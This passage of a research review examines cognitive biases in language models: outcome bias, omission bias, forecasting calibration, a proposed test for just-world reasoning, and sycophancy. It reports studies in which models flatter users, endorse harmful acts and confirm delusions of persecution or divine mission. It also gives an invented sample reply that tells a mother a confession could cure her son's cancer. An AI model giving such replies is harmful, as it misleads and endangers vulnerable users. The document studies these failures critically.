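| Rating | Cohen's d, one outcome shown | Cohen's d, both outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Should have expected harm | 5.97 | 1.76 |
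| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Deserved punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

GPT-4 was more consistent, putting the probability of harm at 50% for both outcomes in all 99 usable responses. Its ratings of recklessness and negligence also did not differ significantly between outcomes. But it assigned more blame and punishment when the act ended badly. Hindsight bias cannot explain this, because GPT-4 judged the harm equally likely in both cases. Its ratings in effect reflected moral luck, as many people's do. By contrast, most of the effects in Llama 2 grew when it was shown both outcomes.

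### Medical decisions and everyday predictions

*Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a medical case much like the surgeons' case. GPT-4 played 500 clinicians who differed in specialty, experience and other characteristics, and each responded to two versions of ten cases. In this case, the two versions gave the same clinical facts except for the patient's outcome. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 rated the treatment inappropriate 85% of the time when the patient did badly and never when the patient did well. Petrova gives no figure for doctors on this case. Because one model played all 500 clinicians, their responses are not 500 independent judgments.

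*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on ten scenarios and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. Hindsight bias persisted across the models. One model reduced six of the ten biases, but its recommendations hardly varied. That makes the improvement harder to interpret, because the study measured bias as the difference between a model's answers to two versions of a scenario, and a model that always gave the same advice would show no bias by that measure.

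Newer models gave a different result on a narrower question. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested hindsight with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. A model first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, where it could not see those estimates, it learned that one outcome had happened and had to set this aside and predict from the situation alone. Jhang averaged the change over both outcomes:

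b = ½ × [(later estimate of outcome 1 − first estimate) + (later estimate of outcome 2 − first estimate)]

For example, suppose a model gives a cyclist on an icy road a 30% chance of falling and a 60% chance of getting home late. It puts the chance of a fall at 28% when told that the cyclist fell, and the chance of getting home late at 59% when told that the cyclist got home late. Then b is ½ × (−2 − 1) = −1.5 percentage points. Hindsight bias would make b positive, because people tend to raise their estimates once they know what happened.

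The value of b was negative for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The statistical lower bounds on the average drop ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and setting. The models may have corrected slightly too far, although Jhang notes that the wording of the task, earlier exposure to the public test items or noise in the first estimates could also explain the result. Removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and those of Gemini's high setting by 0.9 points. The study does not report people's answers to the same retrospective questions, so it does not allow an exact comparison between models and people.

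Jhang's models estimated the chances of ordinary events, whereas the medical models judged whether a treatment had been appropriate. A model could do well on the first task and badly on the second, much as GPT-4 rated both drivers' conduct as equally risky but assigned them different amounts of blame. Researchers could check whether current models do this by asking them for a probability, a rating of the decision and a rating of deserved punishment in the same case.

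Recent studies of moral judgment mostly vary something other than the outcome. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) induced anger in reasoning models before they judged negligent acts, and found large differences in how anger and reasoning together affected their ratings. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found that most of 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefits of breaking it were spelled out. A decider can reasonably weigh benefits that are known in advance, so this shift is not outcome bias. People reacted less to such benefits (a shift of 8 percentage points) than to learning that the person affected was close to them (12 points).

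### What broad tests of bias include

Several research teams have tested language models on many cognitive biases at once. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of judgment and decision situations. Biases fell by up to 39.5% with larger models and by up to 14.9% with more detailed prompts.

Jhang describes a 2025 battery by Malberg and colleagues that covered 30 biases in 20 models, including hindsight bias. Jhang's own tests covered five areas:

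- anchoring, or being drawn towards a number mentioned earlier
- hindsight
- neglect of base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with
- the conjunction fallacy, or rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone
- preference for the status quo or a default option

Just-world belief and teleological bias do not appear to be standard items in such batteries. Hindsight bias is close to just-world belief because it can make a misfortune look like evidence of fault. The medical scenarios also include the post hoc fallacy, which is assuming that one event caused another because it came first. This fallacy is related to illusions of causality but doesn't involve purpose. A good overall score on one of these batteries is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's answers treat misfortune as deserved or events as intended.

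An overall score also hides the fact that models show some biases more strongly than people, others less strongly, and at least one in reverse. GPT-4 was more affected than doctors by the way a lung cancer operation was described. According to Petrova, it recommended surgery 75% of the time when given survival rates and 12% when given the equivalent death rates, a gap of 63 percentage points compared with 34 among doctors. But it was almost perfect at using base rates, which doctors often neglect. Jhang cites a 2026 study in which GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of judgments and people did so in 58.5%. The models in Malberg's study preferred change to the status quo on average, whereas people usually prefer the status quo.

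The effect of reasoning depends on the bias. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared ordinary and reasoning versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B on 1,273 medical cases covering seven biases, and found that reasoning did not protect against them. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, switching on reasoning made only a marginal difference. By contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) examined biases in grading other models' answers, such as preferring the longer answer or the one that came first, and found that a thinking mode made a model more consistent on every bias tested.

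The difference may arise because a grader can use written steps to check each answer against the task, which reduces the influence of length and order. Discounting a patient's death is harder because the death looks relevant and a model can easily write a plausible argument from it. Longer answers that mention bias are not necessarily less biased. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025), an OpenAI model told to keep cognitive biases in mind gave answers that were 50% longer and discussed such biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

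### A bias larger than the human one

The clearest recent example of models exaggerating a human bias concerns the difference between acting and doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four studies on realistic moral dilemmas. The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

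People often judge a harmful action more severely than a failure to act that does the same harm, a tendency called omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was. Braun found a similar tendency when models answered questions about legal texts.

An invented example shows how these two tendencies combine. Someone discovers that a colleague is falsifying safety records and asks a model, "Should I report it?" The model answers "yes" 20% of the time. When the question is "Should I keep quiet?", it answers "no" 60% of the time. Both answers favour reporting, so the gap of 40 percentage points comes from the wording. Averaged across the two questions, the model favours reporting 40% of the time and silence 60% of the time. That preference for silence would be evidence of omission bias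 only if reporting did no more harm than silence, since doing nothing is sometimes the right choice.

Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning and concluded that the fine-tuning probably caused both biases. Such fine-tuning can therefore make a model more biased than the people whose writing it learned from. Their study concerned choices people have yet to make, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning also makes models judge past decisions by their outcomes.

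A general tendency to give extreme ratings could also make a model's outcome bias look larger. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (Ohio State University, 2026) describes research in which two OpenAI models predicted people's moral ratings of 60 situations. In 52 of them, the predictions differed clearly from the average ratings of 940 people. The models tended to rate bad actions as worse than people did, and good and neutral ones as better. If a model treats the surgeon whose patient died as a bad case and the other surgeon as a good one, this tendency would widen the gap between their ratings.

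## Forecasts and risk estimates

Someone who expects life to be fair may misjudge the future as well as the past. Suppose two restaurants stand side by side on a street that a river floods about one spring in ten. One owner gave free meals to neighbours who had lost their jobs, while the other cheated the waiters out of their tips. The river will reach both buildings or neither, so each has a 10% chance of flooding next spring. A forecaster who puts the risk at 7% for the generous owner and 13% for the cheat is adjusting for what the owners deserve, which has no effect on the chance of a flood.

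Belief in purpose could distort the forecast differently. If a flood would wash away a floor and reveal a Roman mosaic, someone who thinks events happen for a reason might consider the flood more likely because some good would come of it.

A language model with these tendencies would overestimate the probability of outcomes that complete a story, reward the deserving or punish wrongdoers. It would underestimate the probability of undeserved or pointless harm, such as a falling branch killing a careful hiker. No published study appears to have tested any of these predictions.

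One reason to expect these errors is that novelists and screenwriters often punish their villains, so a model could learn to expect such endings without any belief about justice. The small models in Ma and Miyao's study also tended to assume that a carpenter who was building a gazebo had finished it, though that was a mistake about what a sentence implies, not a forecast. Models mostly reject the statement that everything happens for a reason, which is some evidence against the errors, but such general answers are a poor guide to behaviour.

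What people deserve can also be evidence of what will happen to them. An employer who cheats waiters is more likely to face a lawsuit than one who pays them properly, and a careful driver is less likely to crash. Predicting more trouble for wrongdoers is an error only if the forecast exceeds the actual rate of such trouble, which is the standard for every forecast in this section.

### How the Brier score works

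One outcome says little about the quality of a forecast, because an event with a 10% chance still happens one time in ten. Researchers therefore average a score over many questions. A common choice is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

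If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can avoid the term p(1 − p), because the event is uncertain. The term (f − p)² is the error added by giving the wrong probability. The table shows both for an event with a 10% chance.

| Forecast | Unavoidable part | Cost of the error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
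| 25% | 0.09 | 0.0225 | 0.1125 |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.0064 | 0.0964 |

The 2% forecast understates the risk fivefold but incurs very little penalty. This matters because the errors expected from just-world reasoning include underestimates of harm that was already unlikely.

### How well models forecast in late 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of forecasting bots built on language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten Pros beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.935).

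On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. For example, the bots would score −0.26 if they gave the outcome 49.87% and the Pros gave it 50%. Individual questions show larger differences in both directions, which partly cancel out in the average.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
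|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten human Pros beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots for the team also mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

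The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to people and machines. In September 2025 an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was leading that summer's Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won the Cup.

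A third comparison uses ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems probably match superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

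Most of the top systems come from start-ups that add software to a language model, for example to search the news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. Someone who asks a chatbot for a quick probability may therefore get a worse forecast than these results suggest.

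### How a good average can hide a bad forecast

A model could do well in all these contests and still misjudge undeserved harm. Suppose a tournament has 200 yes-or-no questions, and ten concern misfortunes that the victims did not bring on themselves, each with a true chance of 10%. If a model gives the correct probability on the other 190 questions but 2% on these ten, its average Brier score rises by 0.0064 × 10 ÷ 200, or 0.00032.

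This change would be too small to notice. In one test in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the standard errors of 12 models' average scores ranged from 0.011 to 0.022, at least 30 times as large as the change. Under the Metaculus score, which penalises the error more heavily, a forecaster who makes it can expect to score 8.4 points lower on each of the ten questions than a rival who answers 10%. But that lowers the average over all 200 questions by only about 0.4 points, and Wilson could not distinguish a one-point change between spring and summer from chance.

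Underestimating a risk could lead someone who relies on the forecast to make the wrong decision. If a flood would cost a restaurant owner $100,000 and a barrier that prevents the damage costs $5,000, the barrier is worth buying at the actual risk of 10%, when the expected loss is $10,000. If the forecast puts the risk at 2%, the owner would calculate an expected loss of $2,000 and sensibly but wrongly decide not to buy the barrier.

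Forecasters who are skilled on most subjects can still do badly on a particular one, such as AI progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated underestimates suggest a systematic error, though not one that involves beliefs about what anyone deserves.

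### The lean towards "yes"

In an early study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked 12 language models 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, on subjects from interest rates to Indian air quality. They took the median forecast on each question as the models' joint answer. This "silicon crowd" had an average Brier score of 0.20, close to the 0.19 of a crowd drawn from 925 human forecasters.

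The models' individual forecasts averaged 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this overestimate may be the models' version of people's tendency to agree with survey statements. The size of the error is uncertain because there were so few questions. Forecasts averaging 57% imply that about 18 events would happen, and the actual number could easily be 14 by chance alone.

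A bias towards answering "yes" can look like just-world reasoning if researchers ask each question in only one form. A model with this bias would overestimate the chance that a jury convicts a fraudster, but it would also overestimate the chance of acquittal if asked about that instead. A model biased towards outcomes in which wrongdoers are punished would overestimate the chance of conviction and underestimate the chance of acquittal. Researchers can distinguish the two biases by asking both questions.

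Newer models may not share the habit of expecting efforts to succeed. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, reports that most of the wins it examined for Claude Opus 5 were correct "no" answers to questions about deadlines. These questions typically ask whether someone will finish something by a given date, so a model that expected every effort to succeed would do badly on them. But the wins don't show how often the model was wrong, and Claude Opus 5 may also have had more recent information than some competing models.

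### Calibration and caution

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they consider 70% likely happen. Schoenegger and colleagues measured calibration by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities, such as those around 70%, and comparing each group's average forecast with the share of events that happened. They then averaged the squared differences, giving larger groups more weight.

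The silicon crowd scored 0.041, the score a forecaster would get by being 20 percentage points off in every group. Each group contained few questions, so chance probably made the calibration look worse than it was. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Falcon-180B had the best calibration of the 12 models (0.027), but its Brier score of 0.21 was worse than GPT-4's 0.15. A forecaster who always predicted the events' average frequency would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

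Later developers worked on a different problem, models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes how AIA Forecaster, a system from November 2025, corrects for this by statistically adjusting its final probabilities. The bias affects forecasts of rare events most. If a model moves every forecast a fifth of the way towards 50%, it gives a probability of 42% to an event with a 40% chance, and 10.8% to one with a 1% chance.

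Such caution would raise the estimated flood risk from 10% to 18% for both restaurant owners. The increase is the same for the generous owner and the cheat, so the caution is not just-world reasoning. It could even hide a tendency to underestimate undeserved harm, because caution raises the estimate while that tendency lowers it.

### Logical consistency

Researchers can detect some forecasting errors before anyone knows the outcome. If a forecaster gives the Democratic and Republican candidates each a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one figure must be wrong. A bettor could exploit the mistake by selling the forecaster a 60-cent bet on each candidate that pays a dollar if that candidate wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar.

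Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency. For a forecast p that an event will happen and a separate forecast q that it will not, the measure is:

v = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If p and q add up to 1, v is zero. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss the correct total by the same ten points but give about 0.057. The measure penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1, where a few points can multiply the estimated risk or reduce it to almost nothing.

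The researchers applied ten such rules to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. One rule concerns conditional forecasts. If a drought has a 40% chance and would bring a 50% chance of crop failure, the chance of both must be 20%. Models that followed the rules more closely had better Brier scores, with correlations above 0.9 for some of the rules about conditional probabilities. But forcing a model's answers to be consistent did not make its forecasts more accurate.

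A just-world error could pass every one of these consistency checks. If a model gives the generous owner a 7% chance of a flood and a 93% chance of staying dry, the two probabilities add up to 100%, as they do if it gives the cheat 13% and 87%. The checks don't measure whether these probabilities match the river's actual flood risk.

### When a forecast becomes a story

The experiments closest to the prediction about stories varied only how researchers asked for the forecast. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021 about events of 2022. They either asked directly or asked for a story set in the future, in which characters looked back on what had happened. Across 100 prompts, ChatGPT-4's predictions were significantly more accurate when it told stories.

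*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found the opposite of Pham and Cunningham's result, with models doing better when asked directly than when given a story prompt. GPT-4.1 had the best average Brier score with a story prompt, at 0.18. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.27 and GPT-4o mini 0.30, so both would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The two studies used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't show why stories helped in one and hurt in the other.

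Telling a story can change a forecast without shifting it toward just or purposeful outcomes, because a writer normally has to choose one ending instead of dividing the probability among several. The scores measure the models' accuracy, but not whether their stories rewarded good people more often than life does. Testing that would require sorting the questions by who benefited and whether they deserved to.

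### A paired-question test

A direct test would use pairs of questions with the same base rate that differ only in whether the person affected deserves the result. The invented example below adds a piece of good luck to the flood. The town allocates market stalls by random draw, and one applicant in ten gets a stall. The correct answer is 10% in every case.

| Event next spring | Forecast for the generous owner | Forecast for the cheat | Gap in the just-world direction |
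|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a stall in the draw | 13% | 9% | 4 points |
| Restaurant floods | 8% | 12% | 4 points |

The just-world effect, J, is the average of the two gaps:

J = ½ × [(good luck for the deserving − good luck for the undeserving) + (bad luck for the undeserving − bad luck for the deserving)]

In this example, J is ½ × (4 + 4) = 4 percentage points. A model would score zero if its estimates did not depend on what the owners deserved, and below zero if it predicted worse outcomes for more deserving owners.

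Using forecasts of both good and bad luck removes several of the other errors. If a bias towards answering "yes" added five points to every forecast, J would still be 4. J would also stay at 4 if general optimism raised every forecast of good luck by three points and lowered every forecast of bad luck by three. Moving all the forecasts a fifth of the way towards 50% would reduce J to 3.2 but could not create an effect where there was none.

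Weather, random draws and inherited diseases are suitable events for these questions because their outcomes do not depend on anyone's conduct. Trials and elections are unsuitable because juries and voters respond to conduct. The questions should also make the model work out the base rate, for instance from a list of past floods, since a model told that the risk is 10% may simply repeat the number.

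A model might also predict good outcomes for a generous person because the description is pleasant, regardless of what the person deserves. Researchers could check this by including an owner who is funny and popular but has done nothing especially good or bad. If the forecasts for that owner matched those for the generous owner, the tone of the text would be a better explanation than just-world reasoning. To test for teleological bias, researchers could leave out the owners' conduct and vary only whether the flood would reveal the mosaic.

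The test would be inexpensive. If a model's answers to the same question typically vary by five points, 100 sets of four questions would measure J to within about one point either way. Each question should go in a separate conversation so that the model cannot make its answers match.

Few real-life events are certain to be unaffected by conduct, but a simulated world could supply more. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see how often each result occurs. They could compare a ruler who keeps treaties with one who breaks them. The replays would show how much breaking treaties raises the chance of defeat, if at all, and only a forecast of a larger increase would count as a just-world error.

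### Accidents, disease and disasters

No published study appears to have settled whether current models are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about misfortune. The models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested described the world as less safe than people do, but a model could describe the world that way and still estimate the risk of a house fire correctly, or underestimate it.

Ordinary forecasting scores can't show whether a model is optimistic either, even when researchers publish them separately for health or the environment. The Brier score squares the error, so estimates of 5% and 15% have the same expected score when the true risk is 10%. A test of optimism has to keep the direction of the error, for example by subtracting the percentage of events that happened from the average forecast. For Schoenegger and colleagues' models, the average forecast was 57% and 45% of the events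 happened, so the forecasts were about 12 points too high on average.

Even that figure doesn't show whether the models were pessimistic, because "yes" can be good or bad news. A model biased towards "yes" will seem pessimistic when asked whether a dam will fail and optimistic when asked whether it will hold. Excessive caution can also look like pessimism or optimism, because a model that keeps its forecasts close to 50% will overestimate rare disasters and underestimate common harms.

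Much of the advice people want about risk is also conditional, such as what will happen if they take a medicine, move house or build a wall. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts expected gradual improvement but thought that AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions.

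Even a correct conditional forecast may not show how a flood wall affects the risk of flooding. Towns with flood walls may flood more often than towns without them, because engineers build walls where rivers are more likely to flood.

A just-world error would be hardest to recognise in forecasts about disease, because conduct often does affect the risk. Smokers are more likely to get lung cancer than people who have never smoked, so a model should give them a higher probability. The error would be to exaggerate the difference. For example, suppose the true risk of a disease is 12% for people with a bad habit and 2% for everyone else, but a model estimates 13% and 1%. If the two groups are equally large, the average forecast is the correct 7%, so a test for optimism would not detect the error, even though the model's estimate is half the true risk for people who did nothing to bring the disease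 on themselves. A study would have to report the two groups separately to find this.

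## Advice to people looking for meaning or blame in misfortune

Someone whose child has just fallen ill may tell a chatbot that the illness is a punishment or that its timing was a sign. A model that rejects both ideas on a questionnaire can still agree with them in conversation, because the user has proposed the belief and the model only has to go along with it.

The model continues a text that includes the user's words, and in much human writing a sympathetic listener accepts the speaker's account. Post-training can strengthen the model's tendency to agree if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. One agreement also makes the next more likely. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains that Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written in a conversation. Safety training may reduce the supernatural beliefs a model expresses,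 but that affects only the model's position at the start of the conversation.

Researchers can distinguish sycophancy from a real leaning towards purpose or blame by reversing the view the user expresses. A sycophantic model would agree just as readily with a user who says the illness means nothing.

### Three replies to one message

In an invented example, a woman writes that her six-year-old son has leukaemia. She had an affair before he was born, and he was diagnosed on the anniversary of the day the affair began. She thinks God is punishing her, and asks whether she should confess to her husband so that the boy will get better. The table gives three possible replies.

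| Type of reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Agreeing | It's hard to see that date as an accident. You may be hearing a call to make things right, and telling your husband could be where your son's healing begins. |
| Dismissive | There is no evidence that God punishes anyone. The date is a coincidence. Concentrate on his treatment. |
| Careful | I'm so sorry. The affair did not cause his leukaemia, and telling your husband won't change how the treatment works. I can't tell you what God intends, but many religious people don't believe God makes a child ill to punish a parent. Is there a hospital chaplain you could talk to? Whether to tell your husband is a separate decision, and you don't have to make it now. |

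The reply that agrees with her is warm and takes her faith seriously, so she might well rate it highly. But it encourages her to think that a confession could treat her son's cancer. If she confesses and he gets worse, she may conclude that she has not atoned enough.

It also treats the date of the diagnosis as evidence. Suppose she would have seen a coincidence if the diagnosis had come within two days of any of ten dates, such as birthdays, her wedding anniversary and the day the affair ended. If those periods don't overlap, they cover 50 days of the year, so the chance of such a coincidence was about 14%.

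The dismissive reply is right about the date and the treatment. But its first sentence answers a religious question as if medicine had settled it, and the reply doesn't address what she asked about her husband.

The careful reply corrects the claims about cause and cure, leaves the religious question open, and treats the confession as separate from the illness. It still influences her beliefs somewhat, because it mentions only the gentler view of God, and some believers would object to that. A longer reply can also be hard to take in on such a day.

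### How often models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. Given 6,560 statements about dishonest, illegal or otherwise harmful acts, they endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

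The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's users are not a moral authority, but a model that contradicts their verdict in the poster's favour half the time is probably not weighing both sides.

Cheng and colleagues measured what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user as a person, so these figures do not show that models tell people they deserve their misfortunes. When a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a model can reject that statement and still flatter the user by answering "You did what's right for you". A sycophantic model might therefore agree with the mother that she is being punished, or it might tell her what she would like to hear, that her affair was fine.

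Rates are lower in real conversations. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, the highest of the nine subjects. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not.

The 38% figure for spirituality may include some replies that were respectful rather than flattering. An automatic grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, hold its position, praise in proportion and speak frankly. Those standards suit feedback on a business plan better than a conversation about faith. A reply that helps a widower think through what his religion teaches about death might be good without containing any pushback.

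Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. It tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the invented conversations.

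### Effects on blame and willingness to make amends

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on how such advice affects the people who receive it. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people would blame them, and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or agreed with their critics. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Participants in all three then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version relative to the non-sycophantic one.

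| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, but even there a single conversation moved people's view of their own conduct by a full point. A friendlier tone made no significant difference to either rating, and neither did telling participants that the reply came from an AI. People who considered the adviser objective were affected more.

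The experiments compared two kinds of advice, so they do not show how people would have felt with no advice. The critical replies may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. The ratings also measure what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

One possible explanation is that sycophantic replies leave out the other person. A 2025 preprint of the same work reports that these replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. If so, a model could shift blame onto someone without criticising them.

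Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the model more. A developer that trains on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model's agreement makes people more likely to see a misfortune as deserved or meant to happen. Cheng and colleagues' method could test this. Participants could describe a misfortune of their own and a tentative explanation for it, talk to an agreeing or a careful model, and rate the explanation before and after the conversation.

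### Signs, callings and missions

Some users go beyond looking for meaning in one event and come to believe that coincidences carry messages for them or that they have a special mission. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such users. They took 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, had newer models write the next reply in each, and used another model to grade the replies.

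The table shows how often replies contained delusional content, which includes endorsing an implausible belief, claiming to be conscious, claiming abilities the model lacks, and talking about awakening or similar themes.

| Source of the replies | Replies with delusional content |
|---|---|
| Original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
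| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

The researchers chose the excerpts because the original replies were bad, so almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-5.4 still improves greatly on GPT-4o's second attempt, which is the fairer comparison. But newer models were not always better, and more reasoning did not significantly change GPT-5.4's rate.

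Adding 100 earlier messages to a conversation raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers accounted for how often such content had already appeared. A short test can therefore make a model look safer than it is for someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated users. Their 14 scenarios included ideas of reference, the belief that unrelated events, such as a song on the radio, carry a personal message. Across 56 conversations of 20 turns each, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o, but it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Results also differed between the chat website and the programming interface that most researchers use. When the team retested that interface two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed.

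Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations with ordinary users from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In one group of these conversations, Claude treated glitches and coincidences of timing as proof that people were persecuting the user, and in another it confirmed that users were prophets or had a divine mission.

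This happened most often through agreement and rarely through outright invention. Most of the conversations also escalated as the user built on each confirmation. The word "potential" matters because a user may not believe what the model writes. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, but that figure excludes people who never mention their new belief to Claude.

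The study also found statements about what people deserve, mostly in a different setting. They were common in conversations where users relied on Claude for moral judgments. The examples are about relationships, such as "you deserve better", and they flatter the user rather than blame a victim.

In a comparable estimate from October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, since many would have had them anyway.

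The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who had been harmed. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Sometimes this significance was cosmic and sometimes it was commercial, as when the chatbot said an idea could be worth billions. Conversations tended to continue longer after such messages. Because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed, the logs show what a damaging conversation looks like but can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are.

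### The October 2026 lawsuits

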